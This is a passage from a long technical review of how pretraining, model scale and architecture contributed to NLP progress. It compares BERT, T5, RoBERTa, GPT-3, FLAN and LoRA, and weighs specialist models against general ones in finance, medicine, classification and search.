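Reading in only one direction lowered scores by 9 points on MRPC (paraphrases) and 10 on SQuAD, but by 2 or less on the other tasks. In the last row, an LSTM with no pretraining was added during fine-tuning so that the model could again use context from both sides. This recovered 7 of the 10 points lost on SQuAD, so most of that loss came from how the model read the passage when answering, and less from what it had learned in pretraining.

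The left-to-right version scored 82.1 on MNLI, the same as GPT-1's test score, even though it was pretrained on four times as much text. The comparison is loose, but it suggests the additional text did little to improve performance on that task.

Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT at six sizes, from 3 layers to 24. Between the smallest and the largest, perplexity on the hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23, MNLI accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6%, and MRPC accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.8%. The MRPC gain was more surprising, because a network with hundreds of millions of parameters might well have overfitted on 3,600 labelled examples. In earlier experiments with frozen features, larger pretrained networks had given mixed results.

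Part of BERT's lead came from reading text in both directions, which added 1.8 points on MNLI and 9.0 on MRPC. Later models could not repeat that change. Another part came from the larger size of BERT-Large, which scored 2.2 points higher than BERT-Base on MNLI and 1.1 higher on MRPC, and later models could increase size again.

Fine-tuning added little on at least one task. Devlin and colleagues fed frozen vectors from BERT-Base to an LSTM that labelled named entities, and it scored 96.1, only 0.3 points below the fine-tuned model.

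### T5: the same setup for every task

The most thorough set of experiments came from Google. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started from one standard model and changed one thing at a time. They could do this across very different tasks because they gave every task text as input and text as output, so all tasks shared the same training objective and none needed its own output layer. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the target is "Das ist gut." For entailment, the input contains the two sentences and the target is the word "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". For similarity ratings from 1 to 5, they rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write it as text, such as "2.6". A model could in principle answer an entailment question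 with an unrelated word such as "hamburger", which would count as wrong, but they never saw this happen.

The standard model is a transformer with 220 million parameters, about twice as many as BERT-Base. It has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output from left to right. Raffel and colleagues pretrained it by removing 15% of the tokens from a passage, putting a marker at each gap, and training the model to write out the missing pieces. The text came from C4, a 750-gigabyte collection of English web pages that they had cleaned with simple rules, such as discarding any page with a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code). The model trained on about 34 billion tokens, a quarter as many as BERT, and was then fine-tuned on each task. They repeated this process ten times to measure how much scores varied by chance, and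 found a standard deviation of 0.24 points on GLUE.

They then compared it with the same network trained on each task from scratch. Two other versions help show where the benefit came from. One was pretrained for just as long, but on only 8 million tokens of C4, repeated 4,096 times. The other was pretrained on a mixture of all the labelled tasks, with no unlabelled text. All scores are on development questions.

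| Benchmark | No pretraining | C4, 34 billion tokens | C4, 8 million tokens repeated | Labelled tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| SuperGLUE | 53.0 | 71.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | 50.3 | 80.9 | 70.9 | 77.4 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 17.6 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 19.0 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 25.9 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 39.8 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
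| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 24.0 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 28.0 |

The first two columns compare the same transformer with and without pretraining, a comparison the leaderboards lacked. Pretraining adds 17 points on GLUE and 31 on SQuAD, far larger than the effect of any design choice in BERT's ablations. The gain disappears for English-to-French translation, where the labelled dataset is very large and the pretraining text contained no French.

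These gaps measure how much pretraining helps a large transformer, not how far a pretrained transformer beats the best task-specific system. The transformer trained from scratch almost certainly did worse on SQuAD than BiDAF, a task-specific model with about 1% as many parameters. It gave exactly the right answer to only half of the questions, while BiDAF had an F1 score of 77.3. F1 is a more lenient measure than exact match, but BERT-Base scored only about 8 points higher on it.

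The knowledge in web text alone does not easily explain the results in the other two columns. Training on the same 8 million tokens thousands of times still gave about 60% of the full benefit on GLUE and two thirds of it on SQuAD. Pretraining only on a mixture of labelled tasks gave 80% and 89%. That mixture included the target task's own examples, and both versions trained for three times as many steps in total as the model with no pretraining, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. Even so, much of the gain on these benchmarks did not require a huge amount of varied text.

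### Objectives, corpora and scale in T5

Pretraining itself mattered more than the choice of objective, as long as the objective was a sensible one. A model pretrained to fill in hidden words, in BERT's style, scored 83.0 on GLUE. One pretrained to continue a passage scored 80.7, and one pretrained to put shuffled words back in order scored 73.2. For the fill-in objective, hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave GLUE scores within half a point of each other, and the score dropped clearly only at 50%.

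Raffel and colleagues also confirmed BERT's finding that reading in both directions helps. They took a single-stack model trained to predict the next word and let it read the input in both directions while still writing its output from left to right. This raised its exact-match score on SQuAD from 53.8 to 76.9 with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation.

Pretraining on the uncleaned version of C4, which was eight times larger, gave worse scores on every benchmark than pretraining on the cleaned version. Smaller collections sometimes beat C4 when they resembled the task. Pretraining on Wikipedia and books raised the SuperGLUE average from 71.4 to 73.2, almost entirely because the exact-match score rose from 25.8 to 50.9 on MultiRC, a reading test that takes many of its passages from fiction. News text helped on a test about news articles. Repeating text did little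 harm at first, since 64 passes over half a billion tokens gave nearly the same scores as fresh text.

Raffel and colleagues then asked how best to spend four times as much compute:

| Use of the extra compute | GLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Four times the steps | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Twice the size, twice the steps | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
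| Four times the size | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Average of four separate models | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 |

All of these helped, and larger models helped somewhat more than longer training alone. The final T5 models continued the trend, with test scores rising from 82.7 to 90.3 on GLUE and from 76.2 to 88.9 on SuperGLUE as model size grew from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Translation was again the exception. The largest model set no records there, and on English to Romanian it scored 28.1, compared with 38.5 for a system that used extra training methods designed for translation.

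To separate the effect of the better recipe from that of scale, Raffel and colleagues trained the standard model on a trillion tokens, the same number as the final T5 models. This raised its GLUE score from 83.3 to 84.8. A model of the same size, trained with the final recipe on the same number of tokens, scored 86.0. The recipe therefore added 1.2 points, about as much as the 1.5 points gained by training on thirty times as many tokens. The two gains together were smaller than the gain from increasing the model's size.

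### RoBERTa: BERT's network with different training

*RoBERTa* (2019) describes a similar test on BERT. The network stayed the same and only the training changed, with larger batches, longer stretches of text, no next-sentence task, and a new random choice of hidden words each time a passage came up. More text and more training steps followed, one at a time:

| Model | Text | Sequences per step × steps | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
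|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 13 GB | 256 × 1 million | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, books and Wikipedia | 16 GB | 8,000 × 100,000 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| More text | 160 GB | 8,000 × 100,000 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Longer training | 160 GB | 8,000 × 300,000 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Longer still | 160 GB | 8,000 × 500,000 | 90.2 | 89.4 |

(SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that have no answer in the passage.)

Two thirds of the MNLI gain came in the first step, on nearly the same text. The third column shows that RoBERTa processed about three times as many sequences as BERT-Large in that step, so the effect of the new recipe can't be separated from that of longer training. In smaller tests that held compute fixed, changes to the recipe had less effect. Increasing the batch from 256 to 2,000 sequences raised MNLI accuracy from 84.7% to 85.2%, and the new masking made almost no difference. Using ten times as much text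 for the same number of training steps added only 0.3 points.

RoBERTa's experiments also contradicted a result from BERT's ablations. Devlin and colleagues had found that dropping the next-sentence task lowered scores, by 3.5 points on QNLI. In RoBERTa's tests, scores stayed the same or rose slightly without the task, as long as the model received continuous text instead of pairs of segments. *RoBERTa* suggests that the BERT experiment may have removed the task but kept the paired format.

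The fully trained RoBERTa model scored 88.5 on GLUE using BERT's original pretraining objective. This matched the 88.4 of XLNet, which had taken the lead weeks earlier with a new objective, so most of XLNet's lead did not come from that objective.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

T5's result with 8 million repeated tokens raises the question of whether pretraining needs a general corpus. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. They pretrained a model from scratch on a task's training text without the labels, then fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels. They called this self-pretraining and compared it with pretraining on books and Wikipedia, which provided roughly 10 to 500 times as much text.

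Self-pretraining outperformed pretraining on the larger corpus on seven of ten classification datasets with ELECTRA models and on five with RoBERTa models. It did less well on question answering and commonsense tasks, but often provided more than half of the larger corpus's benefit. Some models pretrained on one task's text also did well when fine-tuned on other tasks.

This fits with an older finding by Peters and colleagues, who gave ELMo one extra pass over the text of SNLI and saw accuracy rise from 88.9% to 89.5%. The same step made no real difference for film reviews. The self-pretraining result also means that some of the gain people attribute to knowledge from a vast corpus comes from the exercise of predicting text, which prepares the network's weights for learning from labels. The result applies to fine-tuning with a reasonably large dataset. Self-pretraining can't produce a model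 that performs a new task from a few examples in its input, because it starts from that task's dataset.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) offers a theoretical account of why predicting text should help with classification. Many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing the probabilities of next words like "good" and "bad". If a simple weighted sum of next-word probabilities is enough to solve the task, a model that predicts those probabilities well must already contain most of the solution. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if a model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, a linear classifier on its features can solve such a task with an error of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing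 the excess loss to a quarter would halve this bound. The proof covers only classification tasks that fit the sentence-completion pattern, and it gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't predict a score.

### Measuring pretraining in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) put a number on the benefit in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained transformers of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python code, and measured the loss on further Python. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When Python was scarce, it followed the formula

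$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \; D_F^{\,0.18} \; N^{\,0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters.

For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, $N^{0.38}$ is about 1,100 and $D_F^{0.18}$ is about 12, so $D_T$ is $1.9 \times 10^4 \times 1{,}100 \times 12$, or roughly 250 million characters. Pretraining on English helped as much as adding about 250 times the Python the model had.

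Because the exponent is only 0.18, this advantage shrinks quickly relative to the amount of real data. With 100 million characters of Python, $D_T$ is about 570 million, less than six times the real data. At around 800 million characters the two are equal, and at 10 billion $D_T$ is only 13% of the real data. The last figures extrapolate beyond the low-data conditions the formula was fitted to, but the advantage does shrink as data grows. With enough Python, small pretrained models even ended up worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the pretrained weights settle into a state that further training can't fully undo.

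The exponent on $N$ is larger, so $D_T$ grows faster with model size than with the amount of Python. A tenfold increase in model size raises $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4, which would otherwise take about 130 times as much Python. Larger models therefore transfer more from the same kind of pretraining, which helps explain why BERT-Large gained more on small datasets than smaller models did. These constants are for transfer from English to Python and would differ for another pair of distributions.

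### How much of the credit belongs to the transformer

BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are all transformers, so their experiments can't show whether pretraining works as well with other networks. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) replaced the attention within the encoder and decoder with convolutions, in which each position combines information only from a fixed window of neighbouring positions. The convolutional models and the transformer each had about 230 million parameters and were pretrained on C4 for the same number of steps, with an objective like T5's. The table gives accuracy for the transformer and for one of the three convolutional designs, the one whose windows widen in the higher layers.

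| Model | IMDb reviews | SST-2 sentiment | TREC questions | AG News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 84.8 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 84.3 |
| Convolutions, from scratch | 85.8 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 94.2 | 92.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Convolutions, pretrained | 93.9 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 93.3 |

Pretraining added 8 to 16 points to both kinds of network, and the pretrained versions scored within a point of each other. The from-scratch scores are again low for these datasets. Without its Wikipedia pretraining, Howard and Ruder's LSTM had an error rate of 5.5% on the news articles, compared with almost 16% for the from-scratch transformer here, so a good task-specific model would have narrowed the gap with the pretrained networks considerably.

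All four of these tasks involve a single piece of text. The convolutional models did much worse when they had to relate two texts. They scored about 75% on MultiNLI (MNLI), against 84% for the transformer, and their F1 on SQuAD was about 70, against 90. Adding one layer of attention between the texts raised the MultiNLI score to about 83%. The convolutional models had also kept the attention between the decoder and encoder. Tay and colleagues show that pretraining doesn't depend on attention in every layer, but some attention seems to be necessary for tasks like question answering.

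Comparisons with the LSTM use pretraining loss instead of task scores. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text with the same context length of up to 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens, as one would expect from a network that relies on a running state. The exact shape of the transformer mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

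A newer study measures the difference in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes on C4, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the unpredictability that no model can remove, and fitted the remainder to a power of the training compute $C$, in arithmetic operations:

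$$\text{LSTM: } L - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad \text{transformer: } L - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. At $10^{19}$ operations, the formulas give a loss of about 4.0 for the LSTM and 3.4 for the transformer. The transformer could reach 4.0 with about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a fiftieth of the compute. Within the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues put the ratio at about 77 for 2017 compute budgets. For 2023 budgets they estimate 352, counting only the move to an early style of transformer.

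The later figures are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations is several orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate for all the improvements together would change from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which should make LSTMs look better than they would in normal use if they mainly fall behind late in a long context.

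Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier estimates that support the general size of the effect at moderate scale. One is a factor of 60, from historical models, and the other is a factor of 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ operations. The result applies to the LSTM of the 2010s, not to every recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports competitive performance from a redesigned LSTM whose computing time grows only in proportion to text length.

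### Causes that are still mixed together

The T5 and convolution experiments isolate the effect of pretraining, at least for fine-tuned models of around 200 million parameters. Both compared identical networks with and without pretraining and found that it produced large gains on most tasks. The effect of reading direction is also clear, since BERT and T5 tested it independently. Model size has a consistent effect too, although a larger model trained for the same number of steps also uses more compute. T5's comparison at equal compute suggests that increasing model size still helps modestly more than training longer in that range.

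The effects of data are harder to isolate. *RoBERTa* notes that its larger collection was also more diverse, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and diversity. Quality is a third factor. The largest comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while a newer, more carefully filtered one reportedly gave a tenfold gain.

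Multiplying the separate effects can also overstate the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements between the LSTM and a modern transformer one by one, and the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7. The actual gain from all of them together, at small scale, was a factor of 7.9. The benefits overlap, so the share of progress credited to architecture depends on the order in which researchers make the changes.

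It also depends on scale. The from-scratch controls stop at a few hundred million parameters, and researchers probably couldn't run one for a current model, because no single task has enough labelled text to train a network that large. In the LSTM comparison, a forecaster looking only at the smallest scale would have seen a useful improvement of about eight times, and could easily have missed that the advantage would keep growing as companies spent more.

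## General models against trained specialists since GPT-3

BERT and its successors still needed a labelled dataset for every task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a task with a handful of examples in its prompt, or with none. Researchers now almost never train a model from scratch for each task, but they still fine-tune models for individual tasks, and small single-task models are still in use. The common claim that general models have replaced task-specific ones therefore holds only if it refers to training from scratch.

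### GPT-3 without fine-tuning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a left-to-right transformer with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tested it without changing its weights. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only a description of the task. In a one-shot test it also gets one worked example, and in a few-shot test it gets as many as fit in its 2,048-token input, usually 10 to 100. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the candidate answers.

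The table compares few-shot GPT-3 with the best fine-tuned system found for each task. The scores are F1 for QuAC and DROP, BLEU for translation, and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: factual questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| PIQA: everyday physical common sense | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 94.8 |
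| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| QuAC: questions in a dialogue about a passage | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE: high-school reading exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP: reading questions that need arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because GPT-3 answered without retrieving any text, while the fine-tuned system could search 21 million documents. The 11-billion-parameter T5, which was fine-tuned and also answered without retrieval, scored 50.1. The PIQA result is less certain, because Brown and colleagues flagged PIQA as possibly affected by a filtering bug that left some test material in GPT-3's training text.

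GPT-3 scored 71.8 overall on SuperGLUE, slightly above fine-tuned BERT-Large (69.0) and far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). BERT-Large was fine-tuned on 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outscore it on the development set.

GPT-3 did badly at comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, one such test, it scored no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues tried several other prompt wordings without success. It also translated into English much better than out of it, which is unsurprising given that 93% of its training text was English.

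Some of the failures occurred because the prompt didn't make clear what the tester wanted. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage shows that the answer must end the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue it. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples. When Brown and colleagues presented the task as filling in a blank, with several examples, it scored 86.4%. With a single example, its score fell to 72.5%, and the same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

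### Instruction tuning

If a model fails because it misunderstands requests, training it on requests should help even on tasks it has never practised. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review with a given sentiment instead of the sentiment of a given review. They called the tuned model FLAN.

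Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out a whole cluster at a time, so that the test tasks were new to the model. The model tested on entailment had seen no entailment datasets during tuning, and no paraphrase datasets either, because the two tasks are so similar. Each held-out cluster therefore required its own tuned copy of the model. Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the pretraining collection.

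With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. GPT-3 was a different model trained on different text, so comparing FLAN with its own base model is fairer. Instruction tuning improved that model's results on most datasets. Instructions add little when the task is already next-word prediction, such as finishing a sentence. On seven commonsense and pronoun tasks of this kind, FLAN did better than its base model on only three.

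Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same tasks without instructions, and it scored much worse on held-out tasks, so practice on many tasks was not enough. Scores kept rising as they added task clusters, up to the seven they tried. Model size mattered most, as instruction tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because the small models used up their capacity on the training tasks. A lab that tested only small models would have concluded that the method didn't work.

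### Low-rank adaptation

Instruction tuning made one model usable for many tasks. A technique from the same year made it cheap to keep many specialised versions of one model. With ordinary fine-tuning, each specialised copy of GPT-3 takes up another 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pretrained weights and trained only a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer computes

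$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is very small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

Each attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or 151 million entries. With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, 24,576 numbers in total. Hu and colleagues corrected the query and value matrices in each of the 96 layers, which took 4.7 million trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning trains 175,255.8 million, about 37,000 times as many.

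The small correction worked about as well as full fine-tuning. It scored 91.7% on MNLI, against 89.5% for full fine-tuning, and 73.4% against 73.8% on a test of writing database queries. A rank-4 version takes up 35 megabytes, so a hundred specialised versions of GPT-3 fit in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Adding the finished correction to $W_0$ lets the adapted model run as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language missing from the pretraining text.

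### Finance

The most expensive kind of specialisation is to pretrain a new model on text from one field. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, pretrained a 50-billion-parameter model using a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. They compared it on five public tasks with three general models from 2022, the largest of which had 176 billion parameters. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran GPT-4 on the same five tasks and added the best models other researchers had trained for each task.

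| Task | Best general model of 2022 | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA: calculations from earnings reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| FiQA: sentiment towards a company or product | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Financial PhraseBank: sentiment of news | 50.3 | 51.1 | 86 | 84 |
| Headlines about gold prices | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

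(The first row gives accuracy and the others F1. Some of the test splits differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little.)

Financial pretraining helped BloombergGPT against the general models of the day. Its lead was even wider on Bloomberg's own sentiment datasets, where it averaged 62.5 against 35.8 for the next best model. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five public tasks, including ConvFinQA, where it led by 33 points. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's size may explain this. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much financial text it was trained on.

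In the last column, GPT-4 was ahead on tasks that required reasoning about numbers and about equal on sentiment. Much smaller specialist models were well ahead on headlines and names, and on identifying relations between companies and people (56.3 against GPT-4's 46.9).

### Medicine

The finance figures are three years old, but medicine offers more recent ones. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical models, each made by continuing to pretrain a general model on biomedical text, with the general models they started from. Each model got a prompt optimised for it, so that neither model in a pair benefited from a shared prompt that happened to suit it better. With three examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. The sequel, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of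 Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), extended the comparison to ten medical models and found that nearly all of them also failed to improve consistently on their general counterparts when both were fine-tuned on the medical questions.

Newer medical models outperform their base models. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher than theirs, in relative terms. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score in that comparison.

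*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, covers 61 models and 30 medical benchmarks. It ranks models by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. General models from late 2025 came first on both types of question, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview leading on those with checkable answers (0.663) and GPT-5.2 on open-ended ones (0.639). The best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth on checkable questions (0.598) and third on open-ended ones (0.568). Qwen3 235B, a general model of the same size, scored 0.603 and 0.516, so Baichuan M3 beat it only on open-ended questions.

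Warner and colleagues also found that medical tuning improved on the base model almost across the board. This seems to contradict the 2024 results, but different methods may explain the gap. The older models were mainly trained on more biomedical text, much of which may already have been in a general model's training data, while Warner and colleagues credit the newer gains to medical training after pretraining. Together, the results suggest that a hospital or company is now likely to benefit from tuning a given model for medicine, but might benefit more from switching to a stronger general model.

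### Text classification

Small models have stayed most competitive at sorting text into fixed categories. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three encoders (BERT-type models, which output a label instead of writing text) and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were prompted with and without examples. The table shows the best F1 score for each kind of model and the range of prices for a million classifications in January 2026.

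| Dataset | Labelled examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Encoder cost | Prompted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: film reviews | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2: sentiment of phrases | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News: topic of a news story | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia: 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

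Accuracy alone doesn't show which approach is better, since each wins on some datasets. The encoders probably lead on AG News less because they understand news better than because they learned how this dataset assigns categories. A story about a software company's profits could go under business or technology, and the 120,000 training examples show which one the dataset's creators preferred, while a prompted model has to guess. Adding examples to the prompt didn't close the gap, and Claude's score even fell slightly. Nangia and Bowman had suspected a similar explanation for BERT's lead over people on Quora's duplicate questions.

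The difference in cost is much clearer, with the prompted models costing roughly 25 times as much as the encoders, or more, on every dataset. Speed is a weaker argument for the encoders than Valdes Gonzalez suggests. On short texts, the encoders took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on two ordinary processor cores, while the prompted models took 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. On the longer IMDb reviews, GPT-4o (0.34 seconds) was faster than BERT (0.48) and RoBERTa (0.62).

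The prices also exclude the cost of labeling the training data. If a company pays 10 cents for each of SST-2's 47,144 training examples, the labels cost about $4,700. BERT saves about $185 per million classifications compared with the cheapest prompted option, so the savings cover the labeling cost after about 25 million classifications. Prompting makes more sense for a firm that sorts a few thousand customer comments, unless the firm needs the extra accuracy or can't send its data to an outside company.

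A system can combine a specialist with a general model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes one that sorts survey responses by topic. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-based model classifies most responses, and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, classifies those where the first model's confidence is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-3.5.

### Search

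Search engines have an even stronger reason to use small models, because a single query can require dozens of model runs. Yuan (2020), in *FinBERT-QA*, built a typical early system for financial questions. A simple word-matching formula called BM25 first picks 50 candidate passages. BERT then reads the question together with each candidate and scores how well the passage answers it, and the system returns the ten best. This put a correct answer in first place 21% more often than the previous best system. (Extra pretraining on financial text made no significant difference, but fine-tuning on a large general search dataset before the financial one did.)

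Re-ranking 50 passages for each of a million queries takes 50 million model runs. At the AG News prices above, that would cost about $290 to $520 with an encoder and at least $13,800 with a prompted model, if each passage needed its own call. Developers still build new encoders for this kind of work, such as ModernBERT, released in December 2024.

### What general models have replaced

Almost all the trained specialists in these comparisons began as pretrained models. The finance specialists for sentiment and headlines are versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the one for calculations uses RoBERTa as a component. The exception is the conditional random field, a statistical method older than neural language models, which scored 82.7 at identifying names in financial agreements. It beat GPT-4 by 26 points after training on similar agreements. When Li and colleagues trained it on general text instead,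 it scored 17.2, below even zero-shot GPT-4. Training from scratch is no longer a general way to build language systems, but this result shows that it could still beat a prompted model in 2023. It doesn't show that training from scratch was the best option, because Li and colleagues didn't include a fine-tuned BERT on that dataset.

Fine-tuning for each task has become optional, because a prompt is now often good enough for a new task. Fine-tuning is still useful when the task has its own labelling rules, when the volume is high, or when the team wants the best performance from a model of a given size, as in medicine. LoRA also removed much of the reason to avoid fine-tuning.

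Small task models have survived where a task is narrow and frequent. But they are poor substitutes for a general model on work like ConvFinQA, where GPT-4 beat the trained specialist by 15 points without being given any examples. A bank that keeps a RoBERTa classifier in 2026 may be doing so to save money, so adoption figures are weak evidence of what general models can't do.

### Why testing with prompts alone can mislead

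With six examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MNLI, an entailment dataset where guessing gives about 33%. Hu and colleagues raised the score to 89.5% by fine-tuning the same pretrained model. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, fine-tuning raised the score from 69.0% to 85.4%. Someone who had tested GPT-3 only with prompts could easily have concluded that a left-to-right model of this size couldn't judge entailment.

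It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from abilities the model already had. MNLI's 392,000 training examples could teach it a good deal, but a prompt with six examples is also a weak way to elicit what it can already do. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, so training on them could teach it less. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the distinction between teaching a model something new and eliciting what it can already do as essential for evaluating capabilities, and sets out a formal way to measure it.

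LoRA offers some indirect evidence for elicitation. Hu and colleagues examined a LoRA update to a middle layer of GPT-3 and found that it mainly amplified, by about 21 times, directions that were already present in the pretrained weights but had little influence there. FLAN offers similar evidence, since tuning on a tiny amount of text improved performance on kinds of task that the text didn't include.

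*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model can approximate its fine-tuned version through prompting alone, given unlimited computation and the whole fine-tuning dataset. Real tests have neither, and their results depend heavily on the prompt. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, a model trained for the task scored 68.9%. GPT-4 roughly matched it with no examples (68.8%) or three (69.7%), and beat it by nine points (78.0%) when Li and colleagues had it reason step by step.

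Weak prompting leads forecasters to underestimate what an existing model can do, including what it may do next year after someone finds a better way to adapt it. It also leads them to overestimate later progress. Suppose a newer model scores 90% on MNLI from a prompt, compared with GPT-3's 40.6%. GPT-3 had reached 89.5% with fine-tuning, so most of the gain would be in responding to prompts rather than in judging entailment. That gain is useful, but later models can't keep adding 50 points this way.

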